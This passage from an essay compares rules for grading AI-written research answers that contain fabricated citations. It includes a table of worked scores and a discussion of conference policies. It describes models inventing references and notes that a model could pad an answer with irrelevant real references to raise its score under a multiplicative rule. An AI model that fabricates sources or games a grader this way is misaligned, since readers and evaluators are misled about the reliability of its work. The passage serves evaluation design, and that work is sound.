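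Spinellis (2026), in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, doubts that policing references is worthwhile, because current checks are error-prone and authors include many citations mainly to look scholarly. Spinellis proposes that conferences instead ask for only the references that the claims need. This is a good argument against rejecting a paper over a decorative citation, but not against rejecting one over a fake citation that supports an important claim. The risk of error matters most for bans, because a false alarm could block more than one paper by an innocent author. ICLR limits that risk by acting only when a senior reviewer has found concrete evidence.

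Graders of AI-written work don't have to decide whether an author was dishonest or careless. Their score should tell people how useful and reliable a model's answers are. Suppose an answer with 40 references would earn 80 points if they were all real. Each background claim is worth one point and the central claim is worth 30. Four possible rules give very different results:

| Rule | One fake, for a background claim | One fake, for the central claim | Twelve fakes, for 12 background claims |
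|---|---|---|---|
| Any fake means a score of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract five points per fake | 75 | 75 | 20 |
| Multiply by the share of genuine references | 78 | 78 | 56 |
| Give no credit for claims that rest on a fake | 79 | 50 | 68 |

Giving an answer zero for any fabricated reference is closest to ACL's policy. This rule is simple, but it penalizes long reference lists. If each reference independently has a 2% chance of being fabricated, an answer with ten references has an 18% chance of failing and one with 100 has an 87% chance. The rule makes sense where a single fake would do serious harm, such as in a brief that a lawyer might file unchanged.

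Subtracting a fixed number of points has a different weakness, which is that a strong answer could lose five points and still pass, while a borderline answer with the same fault would fail. A comment on Jessica's post gives a similar example from the AISTATS conference, which moved papers down one level if an author had broken its ban on AI-written reviews. Fifteen papers went from poster to rejection, but a paper chosen for a spotlight would only have become a poster.

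If graders multiply the score by the share of genuine references, a model can reduce the penalty for its fakes by adding real references. Adding 40 that are easy to find but irrelevant would raise the score of the answer with 12 fakes from 56 to 68.

For most research answers, the best rule is probably to withhold credit from claims that rest on a fake, because the penalty then depends on what the reader loses. Experts can judge that loss with a scale like *DeepFact*'s, which runs from irrelevant claims to "backbone" claims whose removal would break the argument. Even if an expert knows from other evidence that a claim is true, the reader still can't check it from the answer. This rule results in a light penalty for the answer with 12 fakes, which is another reason to publish the number of fakes next to the score.

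Any penalty for fake citations could also teach models to cite less, so graders should withhold as much credit from a claim that needs a source and has none as from a claim with a fake one. Only confirmed fabrications should count as fakes. If the checkers can't find a source but have no evidence that it was invented, they should let the model's developer supply a copy before the organisers publish the score.
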